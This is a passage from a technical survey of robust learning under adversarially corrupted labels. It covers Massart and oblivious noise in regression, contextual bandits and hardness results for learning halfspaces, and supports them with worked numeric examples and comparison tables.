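
For comparison, η²σ² is 0.01 here.

The argument for other convex losses is similar. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as the error grows, so the adversary's extreme labels affect the minimum at least as much as any other labels on inputs of the same size. The rare inputs can offset only about a tenth of this effect. The inliers at the common inputs must offset the rest, which they do only once u is of order ησ. At that point w is of order ηR. For general σ, the rare inputs make up a fraction of order ησ/R of the data, so the squared loss is of order (ησ/R) × (ηR)² = η³Rσ.

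SCRAM avoids this problem because it can drop the extreme labels. The rare inputs also keep their influence on the least-squares fit, because they account for ten elevenths of the average of x² in this example.

The result does not contradict the exact recovery of w\* by rescaled ℓ1-minimisation. If σ = 0, all the inliers at 1/R have the label 0, so moving u away from 0 raises the loss on all of them. This loss rises at a rate of 0.9, which exceeds the 0.1 from corrupted labels, so the minimum stays at w\*. With noise, a small move brings u closer to nearly as many inliers as it moves away from, so the changes in their loss nearly cancel and no longer keep the minimum at w\*. Rescaling cannot fix this. Dividing a common example by its length multiplies its noise by R, and the rare inputs lose the extra influence that their size gave them.

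Convex losses are still a good choice in many problems, because the bound η³Rσ exceeds η²σ² only when R/σ is larger than 1/η. Chen and colleagues also note that Huber regression can achieve an average absolute clean error of order ησ for any inputs. This guarantee is weaker than one on squared error because it allows large mistakes on rare inputs, and it is too weak for their results on sequential decisions.

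### Predicting inputs as they arrive

In online regression, the learner must predict each label before seeing it. An adversary may choose each input x_t after seeing all earlier predictions and labels, and only then does chance decide whether the adversary controls the new label. The clean regret is the sum of (ŷ_t − w\*·x_t)² over T rounds, where ŷ_t is the prediction. For any fixed η < 1/2, Chen and colleagues bound it by order

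η²σ² ln(1/η) · T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. Growth in proportion to T is unavoidable, because an adversary can force an average squared error of order η²σ² in every round.

The algorithm predicts with the same vector w until it finds evidence against w. After each round, it runs the offline algorithm on the examples since the last change to get a vector v, then compares the predictions of w and v on those inputs. Since v is known to be close to w\* on those inputs, a small difference means that w has been predicting well. If the difference is large, the gradient of the difference gives a hyperplane that separates w from w\*. A cutting-plane method, similar to the ellipsoid method for ReLUs, then uses this hyperplane to pick a new vector. The number of changes is at most of order d times a logarithm.

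The lower-order terms grow like T^(5/6). For d = 20, η = 0.1 and R = 10σ, they exceed the leading term until T is above 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. A version that uses gradient steps instead of cutting planes has no dependence on d, but its lower-order terms grow like T^(9/10).

### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner chooses one of K actions in each round and sees only that action's loss. For example, a website may choose which of K advertisements to show, using information about the page and the visitor. Each action's true expected loss is a linear function of its features. With probability η, the adversary replaces the observed loss, as click fraud might. The clean regret compares the true losses of the chosen actions with those of the best policy.

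Chen and colleagues use SquareCB, a 2020 method by Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin that turns an online regression algorithm into a bandit algorithm. In each round, SquareCB predicts the loss of every action. If b is the action with the lowest prediction, every other action a gets probability

1 / (K + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_b)),

and b gets the remaining probability. The number γ controls how much the learner explores. With three actions, predicted losses of 1, 1.2 and 2, and γ = 10, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08.

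The bandit regret is at most of order √(KT · Reg), where Reg is the clean regret of the regression algorithm. Inserting the online bound gives a leading term of order

ησ√(K ln(1/η)) · T.

The dependence on ησT is unavoidable up to the logarithmic factor. If the losses of two actions differ by a small multiple of ησ, the adversary can make them look the same, so the learner cannot tell which action is better. Earlier bounds for corrupted linear bandits depended on R even when the contexts were Gaussian.

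This approach is slow because it reruns the offline algorithm after every round. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives a method based on the Huber loss that takes constant time per round to update. The method also allows heavy-tailed noise without finite variance. For more general classes of reward functions, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses offline regression and includes a regret bound for corrupted rewards.

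### Better rates with Gaussian inputs

The lower bound of order ησ comes from data in which every input is the same. If the inputs are Gaussian, the error can fall below this, as Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*. Their model is Massart noise with noisy inliers, where the distribution of a corrupted label may depend on its input. For small noise rates, the best possible error in estimating w\* is of order

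σ(√(d/n) + η/√ln(nη²/d + e)).

At a fixed noise rate, this goes to zero as n/d grows, so the paper refutes Geoffrey Chinot's 2020 claim that the error cannot fall below order ησ in this model.

In one dimension, the learner can reach this rate by discarding all inputs of size less than some threshold t and minimising absolute error on the rest. The adversary can shift the median label by order ησ, but at an input of size t this changes the slope by only ησ/t. The method works only if the corrupted positions are random. About 4.6% of standard Gaussian inputs have size 2 or more, so an adversary that could choose which labels to corrupt, with a budget of 10%, could corrupt all of theirs. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that when the adversary can choose the positions, the error cannot fall below order ησ.

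The improvement is small in practice. At η = 0.1, even a million examples per dimension reduce the corruption term only by a factor of about three. The improvement is also hard to achieve computationally in high dimensions, because almost all Gaussian inputs have nearly the same length. The learner must therefore look for large inputs separately in every direction, and the optimal estimator searches over all directions.

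The paper gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid this error. The evidence is a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. For these algorithms, reducing the error to ησ/k requires either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them would take about d^(ck²) examples, for some constant c. For Gaussian inputs and small noise rates, ℓ1-minimisation achieves error of order σ(√(d/n) + η), so efficient algorithms probably cannot improve on it by more than a constant factor.

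All these guarantees use a single upper bound η, although Massart noise allows some labels to be more reliable than others. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) assume that the learner knows each example's corruption probability. Their estimator discards examples whose probability is above a threshold t. For Gaussian inputs and noise of fixed size, its squared error is of order d/N(t) + t², where N(t) is the number of examples it keeps. If d = 10 and the learner has 1,000 examples with a corruption probability of 0.01 and 100,000 with a probability of 0.3, d/N(t) + t² is about 0.01 when the estimator keeps only the first 1,000 and about 0.09 when it keeps them all. With the best threshold, the squared error is within a factor of order √d of optimal, even if the adversary can corrupt inputs as well as labels.

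Work on faster algorithms also relies on assumptions about the inputs. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance, in a model where the adversary may corrupt any small fraction of the examples, including their inputs. According to the paper, a learner in this model needs some assumption stronger than bounded covariance, even with unlimited computing time.

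## What other assumptions make robust regression tractable?

Two other assumptions can replace random placement. If the inputs are well spread, an efficient algorithm can tolerate an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt, because no small group of examples carries much of the information. If the adversary can't see the inputs, the algorithm can succeed even when most of the labels are wrong.

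### Dropping the examples that fit worst

Adrien-Marie Legendre, writing on least squares in 1805, advised rejecting equations whose errors look too large and solving for the unknowns with the rest. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, prove that a version of this advice works. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit all n examples by least squares.
2. Compute the error on every example, and keep the (1 − η)n examples with the smallest errors.
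3. Fit the kept examples by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit to the kept examples is nearly exact.

SCRAM, the algorithm for Massart noise with noisy inliers, alternates in a similar way, but a covariance condition stops it from dropping too much information in any direction. Hard thresholding has no such condition, so it needs the inputs to be such that dropping any small group of them is harmless.

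For a group of examples and a unit vector v, consider the sum of (v·xᵢ)² over the group. Let Λ be the largest sum that any ηn examples have in any direction, and λ the smallest sum that any (1 − η)n examples have. The theorem requires

(1 + √2) Λ < λ.

This condition only needs to hold after some invertible linear transformation of the inputs, and the algorithm does not need to know the transformation. The 100-point data set with two possible slopes fails the condition at η = 0.1 because the ten points at x = 1 give Λ = 10 and the 90 points at x = 0 give λ = 0.

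The proof tracks the corrupted examples that survive each round. Let bᵢ be the amount that the adversary added to label i. If the inliers have no observation noise, least squares on the kept examples returns

w\* + M⁻¹ Σ bᵢxᵢ,

where M is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ and both sums run over the kept examples. Only the surviving corruptions move the fit away from w\*. In the next round, a corrupted example survives only if its error is comparable to the errors that this imperfect fit causes on inliers. Combining the two facts, Bhatia and colleagues show that the root of the sum of squares of the surviving bᵢ shrinks by a factor of at least λ/((1 + √2)Λ) in each round.

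For Gaussian inputs, the theorem allows any noise rate below 1/65, or about 1.5%, with on the order of d examples. The surviving corruption then falls by at least 10% per round. The paper proves the result only up to 1/190 and attributes the better figure to a more careful calculation. Diakonikolas and colleagues quote the limit as 1/50 in their 2022 paper. With many examples per dimension, the condition itself holds up to a noise rate of about 5%. At a noise rate of 1.5%, the most extreme inputs in any direction account for about 12% of the total, so each round removes about two thirds of the surviving corruption.

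This guarantee holds against an adversary that sees all the inputs and clean labels before choosing which labels to corrupt. It is weaker when the inliers have observation noise of size σ, because the proven error is then of order σ no matter how small η is. SCRAM's error under Massart noise is close to order ησ.

Bhatia and colleagues also report simulations with 40% of the labels corrupted, in which a faster version of the method took about a twentieth as long as the best ℓ1 solver. But they picked the corrupted positions uniformly at random and also drew the errors at random, so the simulations don't test the theorem's adversary. In the earlier six-example data set, the first least-squares fit has an error of 6 on one clean example and 3 on each corrupted one, so hard thresholding would start by dropping the clean example.

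### Hypercontractive inputs

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, allow a stronger adversary, which can replace the inputs as well as the labels of any η fraction of the examples. They assume only that some moments of the clean inputs are bounded. For an even number k ≥ 4, the inputs are hypercontractive if there is a constant C such that

E[(v·x)^k] ≤ (C · E[(v·x)²])^(k/2)

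for every direction v, with similar bounds on the lower even moments. The fourth-moment condition described earlier is the case k = 4, for which Gaussian inputs have C = √3.

This condition rules out rare informative inputs. Let A be any set of examples with total probability η. By Hölder's inequality,

E[(v·x)² · 1{the example is in A}] ≤ C η^(1−2/k) · E[(v·x)²].

If an adversary corrupts an η fraction of the labels, the affected samples therefore account for at most a Cη^(1−2/k) share of the covariance in any direction. For Gaussian inputs and η = 0.01, this bound is about 17% with k = 4 and about 10% with k = 8. If the corrupted labels are instead chosen at random, the expected share is at most 1% for any input distribution.

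Ordinary data can badly violate the condition. If a yes-or-no feature is present in one in a thousand examples, C must be at least 32 for k = 4. An adversary that corrupts 0.1% of the examples can then control all the evidence in the data about that feature.

The bound on rare inputs also lets a learner check a candidate w. Suppose w fits some 1 − η share of the observed examples well. At most an η share of the sample is corrupted, so w fits at least a 1 − 2η share of the original clean examples. The moment bound limits how much the remaining examples can add to the error, so w is accurate on the clean distribution. The learner only needs to find a 1 − η share of the observed examples and a w that fits them well.

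That search is computationally hard in general, so Klivans and colleagues replace it with a sum-of-squares relaxation, like the one that handles Massart noise at rates near 1/2. The relaxation can use only inequalities that have a short sum-of-squares proof. The input distribution must therefore be certifiably hypercontractive, meaning that the right side of the moment inequality minus the left is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. Gaussian distributions, strongly log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on the corners of a hypercube all qualify.

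For noise with a bounded k-th moment, the squared error exceeds that of the best linear function by order η^(1−2/k). If the inliers have no noise, the error goes to zero with more data, provided η is below a constant that depends on C. The constants in the proof are poor. For Gaussian inputs and k = 4, the argument about candidates works for η up to about 6.7%, but its sum-of-squares version requires 100C√η < 0.9, which means η below 0.003%.

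*Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) improves the excess error to order η^(2−2/k) when the noise ξ is independent of the inputs and to order η^(2−4/k) when it is not, with matching lower bounds in both cases. The rates differ because of the product ξ(v·x), which measures how strongly an example pulls the least-squares fit in direction v. When the noise is independent, the k-th moment of the product is the product of the k-th moments, and Hölder's inequality limits what a fraction η of the examples can contribute to the average pull to order η^(1−1/k)σ. If the noise can be large exactly where v·x is large, only the (k/2)-th moment of the product has a bound, and the limit rises to order η^(1−2/k)σ. Squaring these limits gives the two rates.

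The following table gives the excess squared error at η = 0.01 for noise of variance 1, ignoring constants.

| Result | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Bakshi and Prasad, dependent noise | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Bakshi and Prasad, independent noise | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Klivans and colleagues argued that their rate of √η was the best possible for k = 4. But their example does not meet the hypercontractivity condition, because one coordinate has a fourth moment of about 1 and a second moment of only about √η.

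Higher moments give better rates but require more examples and time. Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm needs (d log d)^O(k) examples and runs in time n^O(k). For Gaussian inputs, k can grow with log(1/η), which reduces the error in w to order ση log(1/η) but makes the running time quasipolynomial. They note that an earlier algorithm reaches the same rate in polynomial time when the noise is independent of Gaussian inputs.

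Assuming well-spread inputs helps less when learning ReLUs. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite results that reaching near-optimal error under agnostic corruption takes more than polynomial time, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

### Why most labels can be wrong under oblivious noise

At a noise rate of one half, a Massart adversary defeats the learner by making the corrupted labels follow a false linear function w′. To do this, it must add (w′ − w\*)·x to each label it controls, which requires knowing x. An oblivious adversary chooses its errors without seeing the inputs, so it can't do this.

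d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, explain the effect in one dimension. Let each label be w\*xᵢ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is the error, and divide by xᵢ to get an estimate of the slope:

yᵢ/xᵢ = w\* + zᵢ/xᵢ.

If x is as likely to be positive as negative, an error of 5 is as likely to raise this estimate as to lower it. The corrupted estimates therefore fall about equally on both sides of w\*, so the median stays close to it.

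Suppose only 1,000 of 10,000 labels are correct. The 9,000 corrupted estimates split above and below w\* with a typical imbalance of about 95, and the median is exactly w\* unless the imbalance reaches 1,000. With 100 labels, of which only ten are correct, the typical imbalance is about nine, so the median is unreliable. If α is the fraction of correct labels, a reliable median requires αn to be larger than about √n, which means that n must be larger than about 1/α².

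In d dimensions, d'Orsi and colleagues minimise the Huber loss. Because this loss is linear for large errors, each corrupted label can pull the estimate only with limited force, and the pulls nearly cancel, leaving a net force of order √(d/n). The inliers pull back with a force of order α times the distance from w\*. The forces balance at a distance of order √(d/n)/α, so for Gaussian inputs

‖ŵ − w\*‖² is at most of order d/(α²n),

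provided that n is at least of order d/α². With d = 20 and α = 0.1, that is 2,000 examples, ignoring constants. This covers inliers with observation noise of size up to 1, and for such inliers both the error and the sample size are optimal up to constants.

The result extends to any fixed list of inputs that is well spread, if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. Well spread means that no group of on the order of d/α² examples accounts for more than 81% of the sum of (v·xᵢ)² in any direction v. This is much weaker than the condition for hard thresholding, where the group is a fixed share of the data. A group of fixed size becomes a smaller share as the sample grows, so even the 100-point data set satisfies the condition once it is enlarged enough in the same proportions. d'Orsi and colleagues show that some condition like this is necessary.

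Hard thresholding can also work with a minority of inliers. In *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) choose the threshold adaptively and use randomness to escape bad stopping points. Their method runs in nearly linear time. According to d'Orsi and colleagues, its error is guaranteed to approach zero as n grows if α is at least about 1/log n. The error bound of order d/(α²n), up to logarithmic factors, requires α to be at least about 1/log log n. For a million examples, these minimum values of α are 0.07 and 0.38, ignoring constants, while the guarantee for the Huber loss needs only about √(d/n), or 0.0045 for d = 20.

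Gaussian inputs also allow a simple linear-time method. It divides each example's label by the matching input coordinate and takes the median of these ratios to estimate each weight. It then subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels of fresh examples and repeats.

### Oblivious noise with arbitrary inputs

*Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumptions that the inputs are well spread and the errors are symmetric. In a generalised linear model, the true value is g(w\*·x) for a known function g. Here g must be non-decreasing with a slope of at most 1, which covers linear functions, ReLUs and sigmoids. The inputs can have any distribution on vectors of length at most 1, the weights w\* have length at most R, and the oblivious error is zero with probability at least α.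 The labels may also contain Gaussian noise.

At this level of generality, the data may not determine the answer. Suppose the error is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A function that is 10 higher everywhere, with errors of 0 or −10, produces the same data. If the model contains both functions, no algorithm can tell them apart. The paper's identifiability condition excludes such pairs by requiring that no two functions with substantially different predictions differ by nearly the same amount on almost all inputs. Knowing where zero falls in the distribution of the errors, for example that it is the median, also resolves the ambiguity.

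The algorithm first finds a direction in which to improve its guess w. The simplest case has symmetric errors and no Gaussian noise. If w predicts too high a value at x, its prediction is then at least as likely to be above the observed label as below it, and inliers make it more likely to be above. The sign of g(w·x) − y is therefore right on average by a margin of at least α. Diakonikolas and colleagues average sign(g(w·x) − y)x over all the examples to get a hyperplane that separates w from w\*.

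The ReLU algorithm for Massart noise can use only the active examples, those with w·x > 0. On inactive inputs, oblivious errors cancel, but a Massart adversary could make every corrupted label err in the same direction, and there might be no inliers to offset them.

When the errors are not symmetric, the algorithm tries many values for the probability that an error is at most zero to build a list of candidates. It then removes bad candidates using the independence of errors and inputs. Because of this independence, zero falls at the same quantile of y − g(w\*·x), the error of the true function, on every region of inputs. After allowing for a constant shift, a wrong candidate is too high on some region and too low on another, so the quantiles at which zero falls on the two regions differ by at least α.

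Under the identifiability condition, this procedure finds in polynomial time a single w with a small average absolute clean error. Otherwise, it returns a polynomial-length list containing at least one accurate candidate. For ReLUs, it therefore predicts accurately without requiring every halfspace to contain enough inputs. The 2022 paper left open whether an efficient algorithm can do the same under Massart noise.

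### The computational price of few inliers

If the inliers are exact and the inputs are Gaussian, a learner with unlimited computing time needs only about d/α examples. It can search for the weights that match the most labels. The true weights match about αn of them, while any other weights match at most d, because a further match has probability zero. Known efficient algorithms need about d/α² examples.

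Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) give evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid the factor 1/α². In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, they prove that any statistical query algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or averages as precise as those from about √d/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

| Number of examples | Order | For d = 100 and α = 0.01 |
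|---|---|---|
| Enough without computational limits | d/α | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for efficient statistical query algorithms | √d/α² | 100,000 |
| Enough for known efficient algorithms | d/α² | 1,000,000 |

In the hard case, the errors follow a Gaussian distribution restricted to evenly spaced values, with a spacing of about α. An error is then exactly zero with probability of order α, but an algorithm that uses only approximate averages can hardly distinguish these errors from ordinary Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise there are no exact inliers, and detecting a weight vector of length about α takes about √d/α² examples even with unlimited computing time.

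Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that efficient algorithms need d/α² examples, but their hard instances can't be used to prove this because they can be solved efficiently with about √d/α² examples. The lower bound also does not cover algorithms that work with the exact values of individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does. If the inliers have observation noise of fixed size, the gap between efficient and inefficient algorithms disappears, because every algorithm then needs about d/α² examples.

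### The regression results side by side

In the table, α is the fraction of inliers, σ is the size of the observation noise and k is the number of bounded moments.

| Result | Adversary | Input assumption | Tolerated noise rate | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Chooses which labels to corrupt | Gaussian (similar results for sub-Gaussian) | Below 1/65 | Recovery of w\* to any accuracy; error of order σ with noisy inliers | Polynomial; a logarithmic number of least-squares fits |
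| Klivans and colleagues | Chooses which examples to corrupt, inputs included | Certifiably hypercontractive | Below a small constant that depends on C | Excess squared error of order η^(1−2/k) | Polynomial for fixed k |
| Bakshi and Prasad | Chooses which examples to corrupt, inputs included | Certifiably hypercontractive | Below a small constant | Excess squared error of order η^(2−2/k) with independent noise, η^(2−4/k) otherwise | n^O(k) |
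| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | Massart | Every hyperplane through the origin misses at least a ρ share | Below 1/2 | Exact recovery with exact inliers | Polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues | Massart | Length at most 1 | Below 1/2 | Clean error close to order ησ, plus terms that vanish with more data | Polynomial |
| d'Orsi and colleagues | Oblivious | Gaussian, or well spread with symmetric errors | 1 − α, with n at least of order d/α² | Clean squared loss of order d/(α²n) | Polynomial |
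| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023 | Oblivious | Length at most 1; identifiability for a single answer | 1 − α for any α > 0 | Any target clean error, or a list with one accurate candidate | Polynomial, including in 1/α |

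## How well can halfspaces be learned under each noise model?

The noise model matters as much for classification as for regression. When the inputs can have any distribution, efficient algorithms under agnostic label corruption probably cannot do noticeably better than a coin toss, even if some halfspace labels 99% of the examples correctly. Under Massart noise, efficient algorithms reach error η + ε. When the data has a margin, they need about as many examples as the best known methods for random classification noise.

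### Agnostic corruption: little better than a coin toss

Error 1/2 requires no learning, because one of the two classifiers that give every input the same label is right at least half the time. The two 2006 papers on linear equations, by Feldman and colleagues and by Guruswami and Raghavendra, also show that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a 1/2 + δ share of the examples correctly, even if another halfspace labels a 1 − ε share correctly. This holds for all constants ε, δ > 0. In Guruswami and Raghavendra's version, it holds even when every coordinate of the inputs is 0 or 1.

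Both papers derive this from their results on equations. To turn an equation a·w = b into a classification problem, choose a tolerance t and create two examples with one extra coordinate:

- the input (a, t − b) with label +1;
- the input (a, −t − b) with label −1.

A halfspace with weights (w, w₀) labels both of an equation's examples correctly only if w₀ is positive and a·(w/w₀) is within t of b, and otherwise it labels at most one correctly. If some weights satisfy 99% of the equations, some halfspace labels at least 99% of the examples correctly. If no weights come within t of satisfying more than 1% of the equations, no halfspace labels more than 50.5% of the examples correctly. An algorithm that always found a halfspace with 51% accuracy in the first case could tell the two cases apart, which is NP-hard.

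These theorems apply only to proper learners, which must output a halfspace. An improper learner may output any classifier it can evaluate efficiently, such as the sign of a polynomial. Feldman and colleagues also proved hardness for improper learners, but only for noise rates very close to 1/2 and assuming that a lattice-based encryption scheme by Ajtai and Dwork is secure.

Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, extended the hardness to improper learners at low noise rates. The proof relies on an assumption about random K-XOR formulas. Each constraint fixes the product of K of the n ±1-valued variables. In a random formula with many constraints, every assignment satisfies about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random formulas from formulas in which some assignment satisfies a 1 − β fraction of the constraints,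 for some constant β < 1/2. Gaussian elimination solves the case β = 0. For constant β > 0, the best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints, while the assumption concerns formulas with only n^(c·log(K)·√K) constraints, for some constant c.

An efficient algorithm that learns halfspaces with error noticeably below 1/2 can also distinguish data that some halfspace fits well from data labeled by coin tosses. It can be trained on part of a data set and tested on the rest. If the labels are coin tosses, every classifier has error close to 1/2 on the new examples, so a noticeably lower error shows that the labels are not random. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can make this distinction, none can learn halfspaces with error noticeably below 1/2, whatever kind of classifier it outputs.

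*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reached nearly the same conclusion from an assumption that cryptographers already use. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The assumption is that certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor, take nearly exponential time in the worst case. This only requires the problems to be hard on some lattices, whereas Daniely's assumption is about typical random formulas.

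The hard data in Tiegel's proof contain a hidden direction w. The inputs look Gaussian in every other direction, but along w they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers whose labels alternate between +1 and −1. Without knowing w, an efficient algorithm cannot distinguish these data from Gaussian inputs with random labels. A polynomial in w·x can label nearly all the points correctly by changing sign between neighbouring layers. This polynomial defines a halfspace in a larger space with one coordinate for each product of the original coordinates.

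A polynomial can change sign only a limited number of times. Beyond its last sign change, it gives all layers the same label, so it is wrong about every point in every other layer. This property is explicit in Tiegel's theorem, where the best halfspace's label is wrong with probability 0 or 1 at each input. Massart noise does not allow an error probability of 1.

The table gives the exact statements, where n is the problem size (the dimension in Daniely's and Tiegel's results) and c is a positive constant.

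| Result | Allowed output | Assumption | Error of the best halfspace | Error that no efficient algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues; Guruswami and Raghavendra | A halfspace | P ≠ NP | Any constant ε > 0 | 1/2 − δ, for any constant δ > 0 |
| Feldman and colleagues | A halfspace | NP-hard problems have no quasipolynomial-time algorithms | 2^(−√log n) | 1/2 − 2^(−√log n) |
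| Feldman and colleagues | Any classifier | The Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem is secure | 1/2 − 1/p(n), for some polynomial p | 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any c |
| Daniely | Any classifier | Random K-XOR is hard for every constant K | Any constant η > 0 | 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any c |
| Daniely | Any classifier | Random K-XOR is hard for K up to any power of log n | 2^(−(log n)^(1−ν)), for any ν > 0 | 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any c |
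| Tiegel | Any classifier | Worst-case lattice problems take nearly exponential time | exp(−(log n)^(1−c)), for c < 1 | 1/2 − 1/n^a, for any a > 0 |

Daniely's results still hold if the best halfspace has a margin, and for statistical query algorithms they require no unproven assumption. According to Daniely, the best efficient algorithms beat a coin toss only if the best halfspace's error is at most about (log n)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 1,000, that is 0.7%, ignoring constants.

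### How less noise can break an algorithm

Polynomial-time algorithms for halfspaces under random classification noise date from the 1990s. They depend on the flip probability being the same everywhere. Suppose an algorithm needs the average of f(x)g(x), where f is the true classifier and g is some function of the input. With random noise at rate η, the average of y·g(x) is exactly 1 − 2η times the value it needs, so the algorithm can divide by 1 − 2η. Under Massart noise, the average of y·g(x) is

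E[(1 − 2η(x)) f(x) g(x)].

Michael Kearns gave a general method that makes any statistical query algorithm tolerate random classification noise. The method fails under Massart noise because the learner does not know η(x), and no single correction factor recovers the average of f(x)g(x).

The same difficulty affects convex losses. In the 2019 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the LeakyReLU loss. For weights w and an example (x, y), it equals (1 − λ)|w·x| if w misclassifies the example and −λ|w·x| otherwise. The learner chooses λ, usually close to η. The loss is positive for mistakes and negative for correct classifications. Its magnitude grows with the input's distance from the hyperplane in both cases, but more slowly for correct classifications.

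Let err(w, x) be the probability that the prediction of w disagrees with the noisy label at x. The average loss at x is err(w, x)(1 − λ)|w·x| − (1 − err(w, x))λ|w·x|, which simplifies to

(err(w, x) − λ) · |w·x|.

Under random classification noise with λ = η, the loss is zero wherever w agrees with the true halfspace and (1 − 2η)|w·x| wherever it disagrees, so the true halfspace minimises the loss. With a margin and a little smoothing, gradient descent on this one convex function learns the halfspace.

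An example shows what can go wrong under Massart noise. Suppose 40% of the inputs are at (1, 0) and 60% are at (−0.04, 0.03), all with the true label +1, and let η = λ = 0.1. If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, every halfspace that classifies both points correctly has zero loss, and every other halfspace has positive loss.

If the adversary flips no labels, the minimiser among weights of length at most 1 is about (0.75, 0.66), which misclassifies the second point, and so 60% of the data. The reward at the first point is 0.1|w·x|, so the loss falls as w turns towards (1, 0). Misclassifying the second point adds little to the loss because that point is so close to the hyperplane. The minimiser has a loss of −0.0245, while every halfspace that classifies both points correctly has a loss of at least −0.024. Setting λ = 0 would work on these data, but λ has to be chosen without knowing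 that the labels are clean.

Other convex losses have the same problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider every decreasing convex function of y(w·x), including the logistic loss. For each such function and each margin γ up to about 0.18, they construct a distribution on which the minimiser misclassifies at least a fraction min(η/(8γ), 1/2) of the inputs. At η = 0.1 and γ = 0.025, this is half of the inputs. Minimising a fixed convex loss is therefore not even a weak learner, because it does not guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2.

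In regression with exact inliers, a single convex problem was enough because an inlier's absolute error is lowest only when the prediction is exactly right. A halfspace label gives only the side of the hyperplane a point is on, so a convex loss can keep falling as a correctly classified point moves further from the hyperplane, even if other points end up on the wrong side.

### Classifying the distant points first

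Before 2019, no efficient distribution-free algorithm was known to learn halfspaces even weakly under Massart noise. In a 2003 tutorial, Avrim Blum highlighted the question of whether an efficient algorithm, given examples of a disjunction with 1% Massart noise, could find a classifier with even 49% error. A disjunction is a special case of a halfspace, since "x₁ or x₂" is true exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1/2 for features that are 0 or 1. The algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues settled the question by reaching an error arbitrarily close to 1%.

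The algorithm minimises the LeakyReLU loss but uses the resulting classifier only on inputs far from its hyperplane. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1, w\* has length 1 and the margin is γ, so |w\*·x| ≥ γ for every input x. Let λ = η + ε.

**The true halfspace has negative loss.** Its error at x is η(x), which is at most η, so its loss there is at most −ε|w\*·x|, and so at most −γε. This is the only step of the proof that uses the Massart assumption. Stochastic gradient descent can then find weights w whose average loss is at most −γε/2.

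**Negative loss implies low error in some distant region.** The number |w·x| lies between 0 and 1, so it equals the probability that a threshold T, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is at most |w·x|. The average loss of w is therefore the average over T of

E[(err(w, x) − λ) · 1{|w·x| ≥ T}].

Since this average is negative, the expression is negative for some T, so w has error below λ on the inputs with |w·x| ≥ T. A more careful argument shows that some such region also contains at least a fraction of order γε of the data.

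The algorithm uses w to label the distant region, removes those inputs, and repeats the procedure on the rest. The remaining data still have Massart noise at rate η and the same margin. After about log(1/ε)/(γε) rounds, at most an ε share of the inputs remains, and the algorithm can label those arbitrarily.

In the two-point example, the weights (0.75, 0.66) put the first point 0.75 from the hyperplane and the second 0.01 from it. With T = 0.5, the algorithm keeps the correct label of the first point and removes that point. The next round contains only the second point, which is now easy to classify.

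The output is a list of halfspaces w₁, w₂, ... with thresholds T₁, T₂, .... An input x gets its label from the first halfspace wᵢ in the list with |wᵢ·x| ≥ Tᵢ. The total error is at most η + ε, and the algorithm needs on the order of 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

When there is no margin, the algorithm first removes outliers with the Dunagan–Vempala procedure and applies a linear transformation. Every hyperplane through the origin then has a reasonable share of the inputs at some distance from it, so the same argument works. This version uses about d³b³/ε⁵ examples, where b is the number of bits in each example.

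The first step of the argument can fail under agnostic corruption. Suppose 10% of the inputs are at distance 1 from the true hyperplane and the rest are at distance 0.01. If the adversary flips all the labels of the distant 10%, then with λ = 0.1 the true halfspace has a loss of 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.09. Because this loss is positive, there is no longer a guarantee that any weights have negative loss.

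Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that no other convex loss in this procedure can bring the error below order η. Efficient algorithms probably cannot reduce the error from η to opt.

### Finding a single halfspace

The 2019 algorithm is improper, because its output is a long list of halfspaces and thresholds. In *Classification Under Misspecification*, Chen and colleagues gave the first proper learner with error η + ε. They describe the problem as a game. One player chooses weights w to keep the loss low, and the other chooses a non-negative weighting c(x) of the inputs, with average 1, to make the loss high:

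min over w, max over c, of E[c(x) (err(w, x) − λ) |w·x|].

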